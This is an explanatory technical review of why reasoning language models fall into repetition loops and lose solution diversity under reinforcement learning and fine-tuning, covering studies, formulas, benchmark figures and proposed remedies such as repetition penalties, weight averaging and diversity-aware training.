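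Raising the temperature makes it easier for the model to leave the loop but does not help it identify the right step. In this example, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 reduces the probability of repeating from 90% to 30% and increases the probability of the right step from 2% to 14%. No temperature can raise the probability of the right step above one in six, because even very high temperatures only make all six options equally likely.

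The researchers reproduced the effect by training a small network to find paths through a graph. A start node leads to a hub with five branches, one of which ends at the goal. At each node, the training paths moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. The network did not learn to recognise the right branch, and with greedy decoding it kept moving between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random.

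They looked for the same pattern in the letter problem. They cut the chain just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations each from the student and its teacher, QwQ-32B, at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a useful insight, but only one of the student's did. At a temperature of 1, the numbers were 32 and 8. On this one problem, the student gave the useful steps far less probability than its teacher did.

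### When the same small error comes back

Loops can also occur when no step is hard to learn. In a second graph task, the training paths followed one of five branches at random, returned to the start after a dead end, and tried again. An ideal model would give each branch a probability of 20%. The trained network's probabilities were slightly uneven, and they tended to favour the same branches each time it returned to the start. Greedy decoding always selects the most probable option, so even a slight preference determines the choice. On average, the network entered its most-visited branch about 12 times, and it reached the goal in only 44% of cases.

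Self-conditioning does not fully explain the repetition. Greedy decoding never picks the second most likely option, so the context contains no examples of the model choosing it. Yet that option also stayed the same from one visit to the next 60% of the time.

The small student model that kept making the same mistake about numbers divisible by 22 behaved similarly. When Pipis and colleagues restarted its chain from the first contradiction, at a temperature of 0.7, QwQ-32B corrected the mistake in all 50 continuations and the student corrected it in 19. Later in the chain, the student got stuck listing the same sums. From that point, even QwQ-32B looped in every greedy continuation, perhaps because its context already contained so much confused and repetitive text.

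### Why loops become harder to leave

Each repetition makes the next one more likely. In both of the looping chains that Pipis and colleagues examined, the probability of the most likely token rose towards 1 after the final loop began. A small amount of repetitive training text may be enough to cause this. When one in a thousand training paths in the first graph task was a pure loop, the probability of jumping back to the start rose towards 1 as the network repeated the loop. Without those paths, that probability stayed roughly constant.

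Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, measured the effect in eleven open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. If Qⱼ is the probability of completing another copy of a passage after j copies, a loop with k copies survives m more with probability

Qₖ × Qₖ₊₁ × … × Qₖ₊ₘ₋₁

After 200 copies, the typical odds of the next token continuing the loop were between about 400 to 1 and about 65 million to 1, depending on the model. If those odds applied to every token of a 20-token sentence, the model with the lowest odds would write about 20 more copies on average, and the one with the highest would write more than three million. The recovery rate r thus falls with every copy, so a long loop comes close to LeCun's assumption that a chain never recovers.

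Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p sampling, now a common setting, to remedy repetitive text, but it can reduce the chance of escaping a loop to exactly zero. It keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 0.9. Once the repeating token reaches 0.9 alone, the model can't choose any other. At this threshold, between 71% and 100% of the test passages, depending on the model, ended up unable to escape. Removing the threshold does not solve the problem. Without any such cut-off, at a temperature of 0.6, Qwen3-4B looped to the length limit in 53 of 360 lists, tables and similar outputs, compared with 59 under its recommended settings.

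*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang et al., 2026) links the growing confidence to attention. The models examined attended mostly to the first few tokens of the context and to the most recent ones. Once the recent text consists of copies, the model mainly attends to those and tends to produce more of them.

### Repeated ideas before repeated words

A model often starts repeating its reasoning before it repeats itself word for word. Duan and colleagues grouped the sentences in looping chains by the model's internal state as it wrote each one. The model began cycling through the same few groups while its wording still varied. Many sentences at this stage began with "But" or "Wait", as the model repeatedly tried and failed to correct itself.

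They used this pattern to predict loops. A simple classifier scores each sentence by how closely the model's internal state resembles that of a loop, and raises an alarm when high scores accumulate. Across eight models, it caught 64% to 76% of loops before the text began to repeat, typically by more than 1,300 tokens. But it also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal chains. Half of the test chains looped, which is far more than usual. If only 5% looped, about six in seven alarms would be false even at the 24% false-alarm rate, and stopping a chain at every alarm would do more harm than good.

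### Collapse as confinement of the internal state

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, treat looping as the extreme case of a broader collapse, in which the model's internal state stays within a small region. They represent the state at each token by the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens. C(ε) is the share of pairs of states that are less than ε apart. If

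C(ε) ∝ ε^d

over a range of distances, d is the correlation dimension. It is about 1 for points spread along a line and 2 for points that fill a square. When a model loops, it keeps returning to nearly the same states, and d drops.

The dimension also fell in texts without exact repetition. One model, continuing an essay on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, wrote sentence after sentence with the same structure, changing only the concept. Falling entropy does not fully explain such collapses. The researchers adjusted the temperature at each token to keep entropy constant, and the model still collapsed when they held it too low. Standard decoding typically collapsed near 2.0 nats per token, which is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

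Their remedy, Reinforced Mode Regulation, changes what the model stores about earlier tokens. For each token, the model keeps vectors called values, which its attention heads later combine. The method finds directions in which these vectors stay strongly correlated from one token to the next, because such directions can carry a bias forward. If the correlation exceeds 0.8, the method weakens the stored vectors along that direction, most strongly for recent tokens. The model's weights don't change.

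At a temperature of 0.7, the method raised the share of 1,000-token continuations that avoided collapse from 8% to 56%. Weakening random directions helped less, which supports the idea that persistent directions matter. Du and Tanaka-Ishii describe generation as stable down to an entropy of 0.8 nats per token, or about two equally likely options. But with entropy fixed at 1.0, only 33% of continuations avoided collapse, up from 5% with standard decoding.

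The method has not yet been shown to help reasoning. The experiments used philosophical texts and models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and a continuation counted as a success if its correlation dimension stayed above 8. A text can pass this test while adding little new information. GPT-5-mini rated successful continuations below 3 out of 10 for adding new information, with or without the method.

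### Temperature, penalties and training

Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy and removes most loops. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower settings may cause looping, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning.

But a higher temperature does not correct the model's learning errors. Pipis and colleagues also tried a version of the first graph task in which the training paths sometimes explored wrong branches. At a temperature of 1, the network reached the goal 72% of the time, but its paths averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. In the second task, where the learning errors were small, it reached the goal about 99% of the time and its paths were no longer than ideal. Raising the temperature therefore works well when the learning errors are small. The OpenThinker3 models resembled the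 first case, since they still wrote much longer chains than QwQ-32B at high temperatures.

Repetition penalties lower the probability of tokens that the model has already used. A fixed penalty may stop working as the loop becomes more probable, so Chen and Wang recommend one that increases with each repetition. DRY, a widely used penalty that increases with the length of the repeated passage, lowered accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations often need to reuse expressions. A penalty based on the number of repetitions instead kept accuracy at its usual level, and only one of 1,800 structured outputs looped to the length limit.

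Penalizing a model for repeating individual tokens has had mixed results. In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026), a penalty covering the last 20,480 tokens reduced the number of chains that looped until they reached the length limit from 44 to 25, and raised the number of problems solved from 71 to 86, in a model with parts of its network removed. But *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) found that a strong penalty could ruin code. On one programming task, 22 of 30 attempts ran to the maximum length with increasingly broken syntax. Penalties also do little to stop a model from repeating an idea in new words.

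Training can remove loops without these side effects. In the second graph task, greedy loops disappeared when the training paths slightly favoured untried branches, and accuracy rose to 100%. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a company post from July 2026, applies a related idea to language models. The company trains the model to prefer other plausible tokens at the point where a chain first starts to repeat itself. This reduced looping in Qwen3.5-4B from 22.9% to 1% with greedy decoding, but training for too long often created new loops.

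Scores on other tests also rose, although the training taught the models no new mathematics or programming. The models could evidently already solve some of the problems on which they had looped, so not every loop comes from a step the model can't find. After the training, the models did better at low temperatures than at a temperature of 1, so some of the benefit that people attribute to randomness in reasoning may come from avoiding loops.

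Reinforcement learning may need to target loops directly. A light round of it barely changed the looping rate of Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning model, which was 43% before and 45% after. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports that a smaller model's looping rate fell from 15.0% to 4.3% after training that marked looping answers as bad, and to 0.4% after reinforcement learning with a repetition penalty.

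### How common loops are in current models

Duan and colleagues tested many models on LoopBench, a set of 700 problems meant to provoke loops, such as calculating a square root to hundreds of digits or solving the Towers of Hanoi. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 5.3% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.1 on 4.7%, compared with 62% for the 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1. Nearly all the loops in the two commercial models were repeated digits. Neither model looped on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 or on 200 graduate-level questions, but 230 problems are too few to rule out a looping rate of about 1%.

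Loops of repeated statements occurred mainly in reasoning models. They affected 36% of responses from the 32-billion-parameter distillation but only 0.6% from an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. Unlike Pipis and colleagues, Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size. However, they compared model families with different training, and among the distilled Qwen models the looping rate fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion.

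The evidence on looping in newer commercial models is mostly anecdotal, and there do not seem to be any published rates for the leading models of late 2026. In a forum post titled *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, one developer estimated that the model looped in 3% to 5% of responses about logic and code. Some providers no longer let users choose a low temperature, as with Claude Fable 5. According to a post on Vincent Schmalbach's blog, the temperature setting has no effect on two Google models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite. Users who cannot see the raw reasoning also cannot tell whether a chain looped or ran out of tokens while still making progress.

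## How training narrows the solutions a model tries

Sampling again often gets a model out of a loop, but not out of a tendency that comes from training. Fine-tuning a language model for reasoning usually raises pass@1, the chance that a single sample is correct. But when k is large, it can lower pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Researchers call this drop in pass@k "coverage shrinkage".

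Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions because pass@k at large k depends mostly on the problems that a model almost never solves. A model that solves each problem in a set 40% of the time has a pass@1 of 40% and a pass@10 of 99%. If training makes it always solve 60% of the problems and never solve the others, both figures become 60%.

### Why reward does not protect a second strategy

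Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) maximises the expected reward

J = Σ p(y) × r(y)

where p(y) is the probability of output y, and r(y) is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model tries strategy A with probability 0.4 and strategy B with probability 0.2, that both always give the right answer, and that its other attempts fail. J is then 0.6. It stays 0.6 however the model divides that probability between A and B, so the objective gives no reason to keep B.

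The training procedure, however, favours A. In the simplest version, each strategy i has one adjustable score, the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, and the average update to a score is proportional to

pᵢ × (rᵢ − J)

The average update is 0.16 for A, 0.08 for B and −0.24 for the failing attempts. A's update is twice as large as B's because the model samples A twice as often. If training follows these average updates until only 10% of attempts fail, A's probability is 69% and B's is 21%. When only 1% fail, the probabilities are 88% and 11%. B has then lost almost half of its original probability, although every attempt that used it earned the full reward.

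This does no harm on problems that both strategies solve. But if the model carries the same preference over to a problem that only B solves, the chance that ten samples include a success falls from 89% before training to 69% afterwards. If B's probability falls to 1%, that chance drops to 10%.

Chance makes the narrowing worse, because each update depends on the few outputs the model happened to sample. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) consider a model that chooses among several equally good strategies and one bad one. They prove that if the learning rate is small enough, training with either of two standard algorithms, REINFORCE or GRPO, leaves the model using a single good strategy with probability 1. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

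*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a different mechanism with the same outcome. In its model, GRPO raises the probability of every correct solution by the same percentage, so the average update doesn't change the ratio of A to B, which drifts only because of sampling noise. STaR, an older method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions, directly favours the more common solution. This analysis and the previous one differ because they assume different things about how an update changes the probabilities. Neither describes training exactly, because all strategies in a real network share the same weights.

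Developers can add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far p departs from the reference distribution. Its optimum is

p*(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With the starting probabilities above and β = 0.5, the optimum is 61% for A, 31% for B and 8% for failing attempts. With β = 0.1 it is 67% for A, 33% for B and almost nothing for the rest. A stays twice as likely as B in both cases. The penalty can therefore preserve the variety of the reference model but cannot add to it, as Dang and colleagues also prove for REINFORCE.

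A training run of a few hundred steps may not come close to this optimum. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO with a weak penalty (β = 0.001) had about the same pass@1 as GRPO without it, but a much lower pass@128.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Narrowing can begin before any reinforcement learning. In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, a 2025 workshop paper, Dang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on ten passes through 30,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems, and sampled 100 chains per test problem. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then fell. On grade-school problems, Gemma's samples converged on the same answers and the same sequences of arithmetic operations, so they had become alike in method as well as wording.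 The group also reports that later reinforcement learning did not restore the lost pass@k.

The researchers attribute the fall in pass@k to overconfidence. When a simple classifier can separate its training examples perfectly, further training keeps increasing its weights, which pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. They trained such a classifier and saw the same pattern, with pass@1 rising as pass@k fell.

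They also derive an upper limit. If ρ is the chance of solving a given problem with one sample, then over a whole test set

average pass@k ≤ 1 − ((average of 1 − ρ)² + variance of ρ)^(k/2)

For a given average success rate, the limit falls as the rates for individual problems spread out towards 0 and 1. The limit equals the true value for k = 2 but can be far above it for larger k. For the completely consistent model described earlier, the limit on pass@10 is 99%, but the true value is 60%. The formula therefore explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

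The effect was weaker in a larger model trained on long chains of reasoning. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, growth in pass@16 and pass@32 on AIME 2024 slowed early but neither score fell, while pass@1 rose at a constant rate.

### Trained models compared with their base models

Yue and colleagues asked whether RLVR lets a model solve problems that its base model, the version before this training, could not. They compared the two versions on six mathematics benchmarks, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models were clearly better with one sample, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of samples and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about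 nine points at 128 samples. Programming tasks and problems with images gave similar results, although there the trained models were compared with models that had already learned to follow instructions.

The researchers also tracked Qwen2.5-7B during GRPO training on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions. The next table shows results on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on the easier MATH500.

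| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled pass@1 on Omni-MATH and lowered coverage by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered coverage by 4.4. On MATH500, coverage rose slightly before it fell. These losses are modest and were measured at a very large number of samples. Someone who draws only a few samples would still do much better with the trained model.

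The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Among about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find but does not give it new ones. They also reported that the base model assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

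Distillation had the opposite effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains solved more problems than its base model at every number of samples. Fine-tuning can therefore widen the range of problems a model solves when the training data contain approaches the model would rarely find on its own.

### Falling entropy

While RLVR raises accuracy, it usually lowers the entropy of the model's output. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. The researchers fitted the relationship with

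R = −a × e^H + b

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Since e^H is the effective number of options, performance rises in proportion to the options the model gives up. When H reaches zero, e^H is 1 and performance stops at b − a. The two percentages fit the formula well. If entropy starts at 0.3 nats and ends at zero, for example, losing 73% of it should bring 76% of the gain.

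Training lowers entropy by reinforcing tokens that were already likely and led to better-than-average answers, as *PEAR* (2025) summarises the finding. Reinforcing an unlikely token would spread the distribution out, but the model samples such tokens less often.

The formula describes training with no steps taken to preserve entropy, so it does not limit what other training could achieve. The drop in entropy explains only part of the lost coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its output had the same entropy as the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

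Low entropy may also make recovery from errors less likely. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that models tended to check and correct themselves where entropy was high. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links larger drops in entropy to poorer calibration, so the model's confidence is a worse guide to whether it is right. Both results are correlations, but if they reflect cause and effect, training that lowers entropy could make new samples more alike and errors within a chain harder to notice.

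### Choices without reasons

Supervised fine-tuning narrows some models much more than others, and reward and entropy do not explain the difference. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the training data. A worked solution usually shows the approach that succeeded but not why the author chose it over others. The paper calls such a choice a "fork in the road". A model trained to imitate the choice without seeing the reason may learn an irrelevant cue instead and become confident in it.

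They tested this with problems made of simple equations, such as n = 10, m = n + 12 and k = m + 3. The equations form two chains of ten steps that start from the same variable, and only one chain leads to the value the question asks for. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B and another small model, EvoLM-1B, on 6,400 examples in three versions:

- Forward solutions started at the shared variable and took the correct chain without explaining the choice.
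- Reverse solutions started at the target and worked backwards, so there was no choice to make.
- Explained solutions also went forward, but first listed the variables that the target depends on and used them to choose the chain.

With forward solutions, pass@1 rose throughout training, but pass@k for larger k rose and then fell. By the end, the models were very confident whether they chose the right chain or the wrong one. A model that picks at random between two chains has a 99.6% chance of trying the right one at least once in eight samples. For a model that gives the wrong chain a probability of 99%, that chance is 8%. Changing the order of the equations, which does not affect the answer, could change which chain the model preferred.

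With reverse solutions, the models quickly reached nearly perfect scores at every k and kept them. The explained solutions matter more because they keep the forward direction and change only whether the solution includes a reason for the choice. Qwen's pass@1 rose from 74% after one pass through the data to 93% after sixteen, and its pass@32 went from 99% to 100%. EvoLM's pass@32 rose from 94% to 100%. These results are good evidence that the unexplained choice caused the shrinkage in this task.

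The same happened when GRPO followed one pass of supervised training. GRPO shrank coverage in models first trained on forward solutions, but not in those first trained on reverse ones. Whether reinforcement learning narrows a model can therefore depend on the supervised data used before it.

The second experiment used real grade-school problems, solved either in words or with a Python program. Half of the training solutions were in words and half were in code. In one version of the data, each problem came with only one kind of solution, and in the other, each problem came with both. As training went on, pass@k at large k fell sharply with one kind per problem but only slightly with both. The models trained on one kind per problem also came to use almost only words for some test problems and almost only code for others, although nothing in the problems called for it. A varied dataset evidently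 doesn't prevent this narrowing if the model sees only one way to solve each problem.

Much of the lost coverage was recoverable without further training. Late in training, making the models begin their chains with different likely first words raised pass@k well above its level under ordinary sampling. The first word can matter a great deal in reasoning models too. Distilled DeepSeek-R1 models checked their work more often, wrote much longer chains and did better on mathematics benchmarks when they began with "Okay" than when they began with "To".

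### Whether the losses are real

The main objection to these comparisons is that pass@k counts correct answers that a model reached by faulty reasoning. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts a sample as correct only if both its reasoning and its final answer are right. The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter model to grade the reasoning and checked its reliability by hand. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with RLVR beat its base model at every number of samples per problem up to 1,024.

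They also offer a proof of why this should happen. Let c be the share of chains with correct reasoning, and suppose that such chains reach the right answer with probability α and the others with a lower probability β. In GRPO, the average advantage (the reward relative to the group) of a chain with correct reasoning is

(1 − c)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive, and the corresponding value for faulty reasoning is negative, so training increases the share of correct reasoning even though it rewards only answers. But the proof treats all correct chains alike. It does not show that the model keeps several different ones, so it is compatible with a loss of variety.

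Lucky guesses also cannot explain everything Yue and colleagues found. They read the reasoning chains behind correct answers to the hardest solvable grade-school problems. The base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, where they could check fewer cases, the base model had valid reasoning for five of six problems. Programming results showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. The lucky-guess objection is strongest for hard problems with short numerical answers and many samples.

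Others argue that RLVR adds new abilities if it continues for long enough. ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu, Diao and colleagues, trained for longer and reported new reasoning patterns. According to Wen, Liu and colleagues, ProRL also acknowledged a loss in pass@k and suggested that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and stopped before the model could explore. They also cite another 2025 study, which found statistically significant gains in pass@k up to 1,024 samples, especially in programming. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, complex puzzles also gave different results from mathematics.

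A model's accuracy can plateau before the model reaches its limit. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), raising the maximum chain length from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens increased a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 55% to 62% within 500 steps. However, this gain in accuracy could come without any gain in coverage.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports parts of both positions. It examined 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong with greedy decoding before reinforcement learning but got right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 samples, and its pass@1 on them was 23.5%. Training had therefore made existing solutions more likely, although these were fairly easy problems. Much of the early gain in a short run came from putting answers in the required format. When training continued for another 2,000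 steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even under lenient marking that ignored format, so longer training improved the reasoning somewhat. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can take a model beyond its base.

For small open-weight models with ordinary training, the newest evidence favours Yue and colleagues' observation that coverage shrinks. Nguyen and colleagues found this shrinkage in several models with up to 7 billion parameters. Duan and Thomson reported it for Qwen3.5-2B in *ROAM-GRPO* (November 2026). Between steps 5,000 and 6,000 of ordinary GRPO training, the model's pass@1 on hard MATH problems rose from 65.6% to 69.7%, while its pass@16 fell from 91.0% to 89.0%.

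The stronger claim, that RLVR can never take a model beyond its base, has less support. The losses depend on the data and the length of training, and GRPO can preserve coverage completely, as it did on the equation task. None of these studies compares a leading commercial model of 2026 with its base model, so they cannot show how much coverage such models have lost or gained.

### Training for more than one solution

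The simplest remedy is to average the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of an early version of it. Dang and colleagues did this with a version saved after one pass through the data. The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the final version and a higher pass@k than the early one. On MATH500, it did 5% to 7% better than the final version when a vote or a verifier chose among its samples. Reinforcement learning that started from the averaged model also reached a higher pass@1 with less data. Raising the temperature, by contrast, increased variety but lowered pass@1. Most of these tests used models with 2 billion parameters or fewer.

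Another remedy uses pass@k itself as the reward, so that a group of samples earns credit if at least one succeeds. If p is the chance that one sample succeeds, pass@k rises with p at the rate

k × (1 − p)^(k − 1)

For k = 10, this rate is 9.1 when p is 1% but only 0.02 when p is 50%. With pass@1 as the reward, the rate is always 1. Training on pass@k therefore puts much more weight on problems that the model rarely solves, and soon stops reinforcing the model's most common solution to problems it solves more often. However, it does not reward using two strategies on the same problem, because the reward depends only on the total chance of success.

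Entropy control limits updates on tokens that are both likely and strongly rewarded, because these updates narrow the distribution most. verl's *Recipe*, which documents the methods of Cui and colleagues, reports average improvements over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model. The larger model improved by 15.0% on AIME 2024 and 14.6% on AIME 2025. *Reasoning with Exploration* instead adds a limited bonus for tokens where the model was uncertain. Gains in accuracy suggest that these methods keep training useful for longer, but such gains do not show how many problems the model can solve over many samples.

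An entropy bonus also rewards variety among outputs whether they are correct or wrong. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's analysis, a bonus with weight ε leaves each wrong output exp(−1/ε) times as likely as each correct one. At ε = 0.1, each wrong output is about 22,000 times less likely than each correct one, but if there are a million wrong outputs for every correct one, wrong outputs still receive 98% of the probability. The researchers propose penalising similarity among correct solutions only, which would reward different methods without protecting errors. This requires a similarity measure that compares methods and ignores wording.

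Other methods give the model a target distribution that includes several solutions. FlowRL learns how to scale the rewards into such a distribution over all outputs. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that FlowRL can still favour one solution because it minimises the "reverse" KL divergence from the model to the target, which penalises the model only slightly for ignoring a solution that the target includes. The forward divergence penalises this heavily, but computing it would require samples from the target. In principle, both divergences are smallest when the model matches the target exactly, so the choice between them matters only if training stops short of that.

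Their own method, DMPO, builds a target within each group of sampled outputs:

target(i) = exp(rᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/α)

It then penalises the squared difference between this target and the model's relative preference for each output, adjusted for length. If two of four outputs are correct and α is 0.5, each correct output has a target of 44% and each wrong one 6%, even if the model strongly prefers one of the correct two. But a strategy that appears in seven of eight correct samples still gets seven eighths of the total target for correct samples, and one that the model never samples gets none.

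Li and colleagues tested DMPO on optimisation problems such as planning short routes, where many answers are valid but few are close to the best. DMPO achieved a quality score of 43.9% on text problems, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on problems with images, compared with 38.4%. Mathematical reasoning improved by 2.0%. These gains are consistent with wider exploration, but they don't directly measure the range of solutions the model tries.

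When most or all of the model's sampled answers to a problem are correct, ROAM-GRPO shows the model one of its solutions, labeled "Method 1", and prompts it for a "genuinely different" second method. Another language model checks whether the new solution is valid and distinct. The original model then trains on the most different valid solution, along with one of its usual solutions so that it doesn't lose the ability to produce those.

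Duan and Thomson trained Qwen3.5-2B on 1,000 difficult MATH problems and tested it on 400 others and on 400 harder problems from Omni-MATH. When they used the method from the start, pass@1 at step 6,000 was much lower than with ordinary GRPO (55.5% against 69.7% on MATH and 14.4% against 20.5% on Omni-MATH). The best pass@16 was slightly lower than GRPO's on MATH (89.8% against 91.0%) and slightly higher on Omni-MATH (43.2% against 41.3%).

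Switching to the new method only after 5,000 steps of ordinary training worked better and raised the best pass@16 on Omni-MATH to 46.0%, about 19 more problems out of 400 than GRPO's best result. On one of these problems, all 16 GRPO samples failed, about half after attempting an approach from group theory, while the new model completed that approach correctly twice. But these figures compare each run's best result, and the new model's pass@16 fluctuated after its peak.

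Much of the extra variety came from incorrect solutions. A Claude model sorted the solutions from the end of training by method. On Omni-MATH, delayed ROAM-GRPO used 0.65 more methods per problem than GRPO across all attempts, but only 0.10 more across correct ones.

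## What more samples and voting can and cannot fix

Drawing more samples does not change the model, so it can only produce answers that still have some probability after training. How much it helps depends on how the rest of the probability is distributed among the other answers.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem with probability 0.35 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.40, while many other answers share the remaining 0.25. The chance that ten samples include the right answer is 1 − 0.65^10, or 98.7%, so a verifier that recognised it would nearly always succeed. Majority voting over ten samples picks the right answer only about 43% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. That is still better than the 35% for a single sample, because the scattered answers rarely get more than one vote each. But the right answer wins only 28% of the time with 100 samples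 and 3% with 1,000.

As the number of votes grows, each answer's share of them approaches its probability, and the vote returns whichever answer the model finds most probable. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) splits the error of voting into two parts. If the right answer has probability p and ought to get every vote, the expected squared error of its share among n votes is

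p(1 − p)/n + (1 − p)²

More samples reduce only the first part. In the example, ten samples reduce it to 0.02, but the second part stays at 0.42 however many samples the model draws.

### Why average success rates mislead

Suppose that a model never solves half of the problems in a benchmark and solves each of the others half of the time. Its pass@1 is 25%. Ten samples per problem would cover just under 50% of the problems, and no number of samples could raise coverage above 50%. If the model instead had a 25% chance of solving every problem, its pass@1 would be the same, but ten samples would cover 94%. A developer cannot distinguish these two cases from pass@1 alone.

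*On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tracks results on individual problems as the number of votes rises from 1 to 128. The next table shows the results for problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition.

| Model | Always right | Never right | Worse with more votes | Better with more votes | No clear trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9% | 11% | 31% | 47% | 1% |
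| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 29% | 13% | 45% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 46% | 12% | 10% | 30% | 2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 10% | 2% | 51% | 7% |

On the problems in the "never right" column, the individual samples were wrong too, so a verifier would have had practically no correct answers to choose from. The share of such problems depends on the difficulty of the benchmark. They made up 4% of MATH500 for Qwen3-4B and 67% of AIME 2025 for Llama 3.1 8B.

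The problems on which more votes lower accuracy resemble the opening example. The model seldom solved them even with one sample, so its accuracy on them could not fall far. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by an average of 10 points on these problems and rose by 32 on those where voting helped. Its overall accuracy therefore rose by about 12 points, although voting lowered accuracy on nearly a third of the problems.

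### The cost of sampling every problem equally

Developers usually draw the same number of samples for every problem and choose the number that gives the best overall accuracy. A minority of problems, on which accuracy keeps improving as many more samples are drawn, push this number up. Wang and colleagues examined 84 combinations of model, benchmark and method of choosing the answer. In 78 of them, problems needed on average less than half the samples they received.

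Their remedy is a small network that uses the model's internal state, taken after the model has processed the problem, to predict how many samples the problem needs. With Qwen3-4B and majority voting, this reduced memory use to 10–57% of the usual amount and time to 40–79%, depending on the benchmark. Accuracy stayed within one point.

Some methods check the samples as they come in and decide whether to draw more. These methods also saved memory, but they usually took longer than drawing all the samples at once. Four of them were slower than ordinary voting in 27 of 28 tests with Qwen3-4B. Modern software can generate 128 chains at once in only two to three times as long as it takes to generate one, and stopping to check loses much of that advantage.

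### One long chain or several shorter ones

With 16,000 tokens, a model can generate one chain of that length or four chains of 4,000. Suppose the long chain succeeds 60% of the time. If each short chain succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of the four will be right 76% of the time. If 4,000 tokens is too few for most attempts and each short chain succeeds only 10% of the time, that chance falls to 34%, and the long chain is better. Even in the first case, the system still has to pick the right answer from the four.

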